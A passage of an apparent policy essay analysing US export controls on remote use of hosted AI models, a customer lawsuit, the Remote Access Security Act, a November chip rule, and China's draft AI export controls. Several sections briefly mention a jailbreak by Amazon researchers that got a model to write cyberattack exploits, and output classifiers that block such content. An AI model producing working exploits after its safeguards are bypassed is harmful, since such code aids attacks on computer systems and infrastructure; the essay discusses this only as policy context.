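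The government's best reply is that access can eventually give away part of what the weights contain, through distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into nearly unreadable object code. A skilled person can sometimes recover source code from object code with great effort, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that an answer from Fable, like handing over object code, shouldn't count as a release just because someone might use it to work back to what is withheld.

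The comparison is good but imperfect, because a distilled model can be commercially and militarily useful even though it isn't a copy of the original. A court might take that more seriously than the rare case of someone reconstructing a program. But distillation takes a huge number of answers, so it could justify restricting accounts that collect them in bulk. It is a poor reason to treat a single question from a Canadian programmer as an export.

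Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that using Fable doesn't give anyone its technology, because then opening Fable to the public didn't publish that technology either. The government's position has a similar problem, because if every answer releases the technology, Anthropic had been releasing it to anyone with an account for three days before the order. The government's position is stronger on Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

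### Treating dangerous answers as exports

Another theory treats the model's outputs as the export, which avoids the dispute over the model itself. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers a model's dangerous outputs. If so, an exploit that Fable writes for a user abroad might be an export, and the provider would plainly have released it by sending it.

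This is probably the government's strongest legal argument, but Lutnick didn't make it. He required a license for the two models, not for certain kinds of answers, and he didn't say which controlled items the answers would help someone develop. Most answers from Fable have nothing to do with cyberattacks. The dangerous answers didn't exist yet at the time of the order, and BIS itself explained that potential access is not a release.

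Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign use could be justified only as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to prevent dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on how serious the jailbreak was. If Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write exploits that no other model could, a temporary ban would have been much easier to defend.

The theory fits Mythos better, because a foreign employee at a partner company can get a working exploit from the model without a jailbreak. Requiring a license for that employee is at least a recognizable use of export law, whether or not it is wise.

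According to the Harvard essay, sanctions law would be an even weaker legal basis for restricting a model than the one Commerce used. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers behind sanctions don't allow the government to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

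Regulations aside, the government has a good practical argument. If a hostile intelligence service gets a working exploit from a hosted model, it hardly matters that the service never held the weights. A control on weights alone would not prevent this. Reddie writes that officials increasingly regard access to a powerful model as a significant transfer in itself. The practical argument is a good reason for Congress to give Commerce power over remote use, but it doesn't show that Commerce had that power in June.

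### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion's software developers in Canada had lost access to Anthropic's models, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion asked the court to set aside the order, arguing that it went beyond the export control statute.

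Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so the court never ruled on the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption. She is not a neutral source, but she is right that the outcome does not prevent the government from sending another such letter. A short suspension is also hard to challenge in court, because it may end before a judge can rule.

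### The bill and the November rule

The Remote Access Security Act would fill the gap in the law. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, five months before the order, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill (U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*) would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of a covered item over a network from a different location than the item. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

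A hosted model would plausibly qualify, and so would a foreign national in Texas using a server in Virginia. Commerce would also have to keep congressional committees informed of its planned rules, including the risk they addressed and their effect on the economy.

The vote suggests that House members thought existing law did not clearly cover remote use. It is weak evidence of a gap in the law, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. The government would have to explain why BIS did so in any future case about a letter like Lutnick's.

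The Remote Access Security Act is still waiting in the Senate. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other export bills, on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defense package. The article doesn't mention the Remote Access Security Act. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress takes over in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

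The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November without waiting for the bill. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed the entry on weights, restricts data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Anyone exporting advanced chips to such a data center needs a license. A data center abroad that already has the chips also needs a license if it starts selling that much computing power to those companies.

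The rule concerns remote use of chips, not of models, so it doesn't settle whether using Fable from abroad is an export. It has a firmer basis than the June letter, because the chips leave the United States and BIS can attach conditions when they do. Even so, WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it. The most doubtful part treats a change of customers as a new transfer of the chips, even though the chips haven't moved.

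### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, or private technology such as their source code and training methods. A model is covered if it meets any of three conditions:

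- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The first condition sets the same computing threshold as the abandoned American rule, but no released Chinese model had reached it by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. The size condition matters more for now because Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models exceed its threshold. A developer could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model, which may be why the ministries added a ranking.

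China would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

Unlike the June order, China's draft distinguishes between running a model abroad and giving foreigners access to it. RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) reports that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. If Fable were a Chinese model hosted in China, these rules would not have required its developer to turn away foreign users.

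This makes sense if the main aim is to protect Chinese technology, which is how ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models. A user who only gets answers doesn't learn how the developer built the model. It would do little against misuse, which the commerce ministry also gave as a reason. The ministry warned that criminals or other groups could use AI to write malicious code and attack critical infrastructure, but they could also do that with a model they reach through a website.

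Technology that is already public is exempt, so the published weights of Kimi K3 would stay free to export despite the model's size. The rules are less clear about publishing a new model above the thresholds. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry has promised automatic licensing for open-source development, which would let an export go ahead once the company registers it. Developers also have a reason to publish before the final rules take effect. Public comments closed on November 15, and companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

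### Matching the restriction to the danger

Controlling the weights makes most sense when a government is worried about who has the model. It is reasonable to require approval before a developer sends weights abroad or to a partner, since nobody can get a copy back. Approval rules don't stop theft, so a government also needs to set security standards for the developer. These should depend more on who can open the files than on citizenship, since an American employee can also steal them.

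A jailbreak calls for a different remedy, because it is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal as a foreign one. As worded, the June order would have let Americans keep using Fable with the jailbreak unfixed. They lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality. If a jailbreak is serious enough to justify taking a model offline, the government should be able to suspend the model for everyone, for a limited time and on stated evidence. Export law doesn't provide for that. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a system with standards and a defined process.

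Restricting certain outputs is a better response to a narrower weakness because it leaves most uses unaffected. For example, a government could require the provider to block a category of exploits and have CAISI test whether the block works. The block depends on a classifier that the provider must be able to fix quickly. If the classifier fails across a whole domain, a temporary restriction on use is the only reliable option.

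When officials suspect that a hostile state is using a model through a front company, they can restrict that company. A list of approved users, like the one for Mythos, is stricter but could not work for a consumer product with millions of users. Reddie also warns that controlling use turns the provider into a gatekeeper that has to check its customers and judge their intentions, although its commercial interests may differ from the public's.

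Countering distillation requires limits on fake accounts and bulk collection of model outputs, which providers already impose. The November rule may help indirectly, because a distiller also needs chips to train the new model. Neither measure requires banning ordinary foreign users.

These restrictions on American companies don't affect foreign open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Moussouris argued in June that restricting Fable and Mythos hurt defenders without impeding attackers. That argument holds for the abilities shown in Amazon's report, because an open-weight model reproduced them, but not when only the restricted model can do what attackers need.
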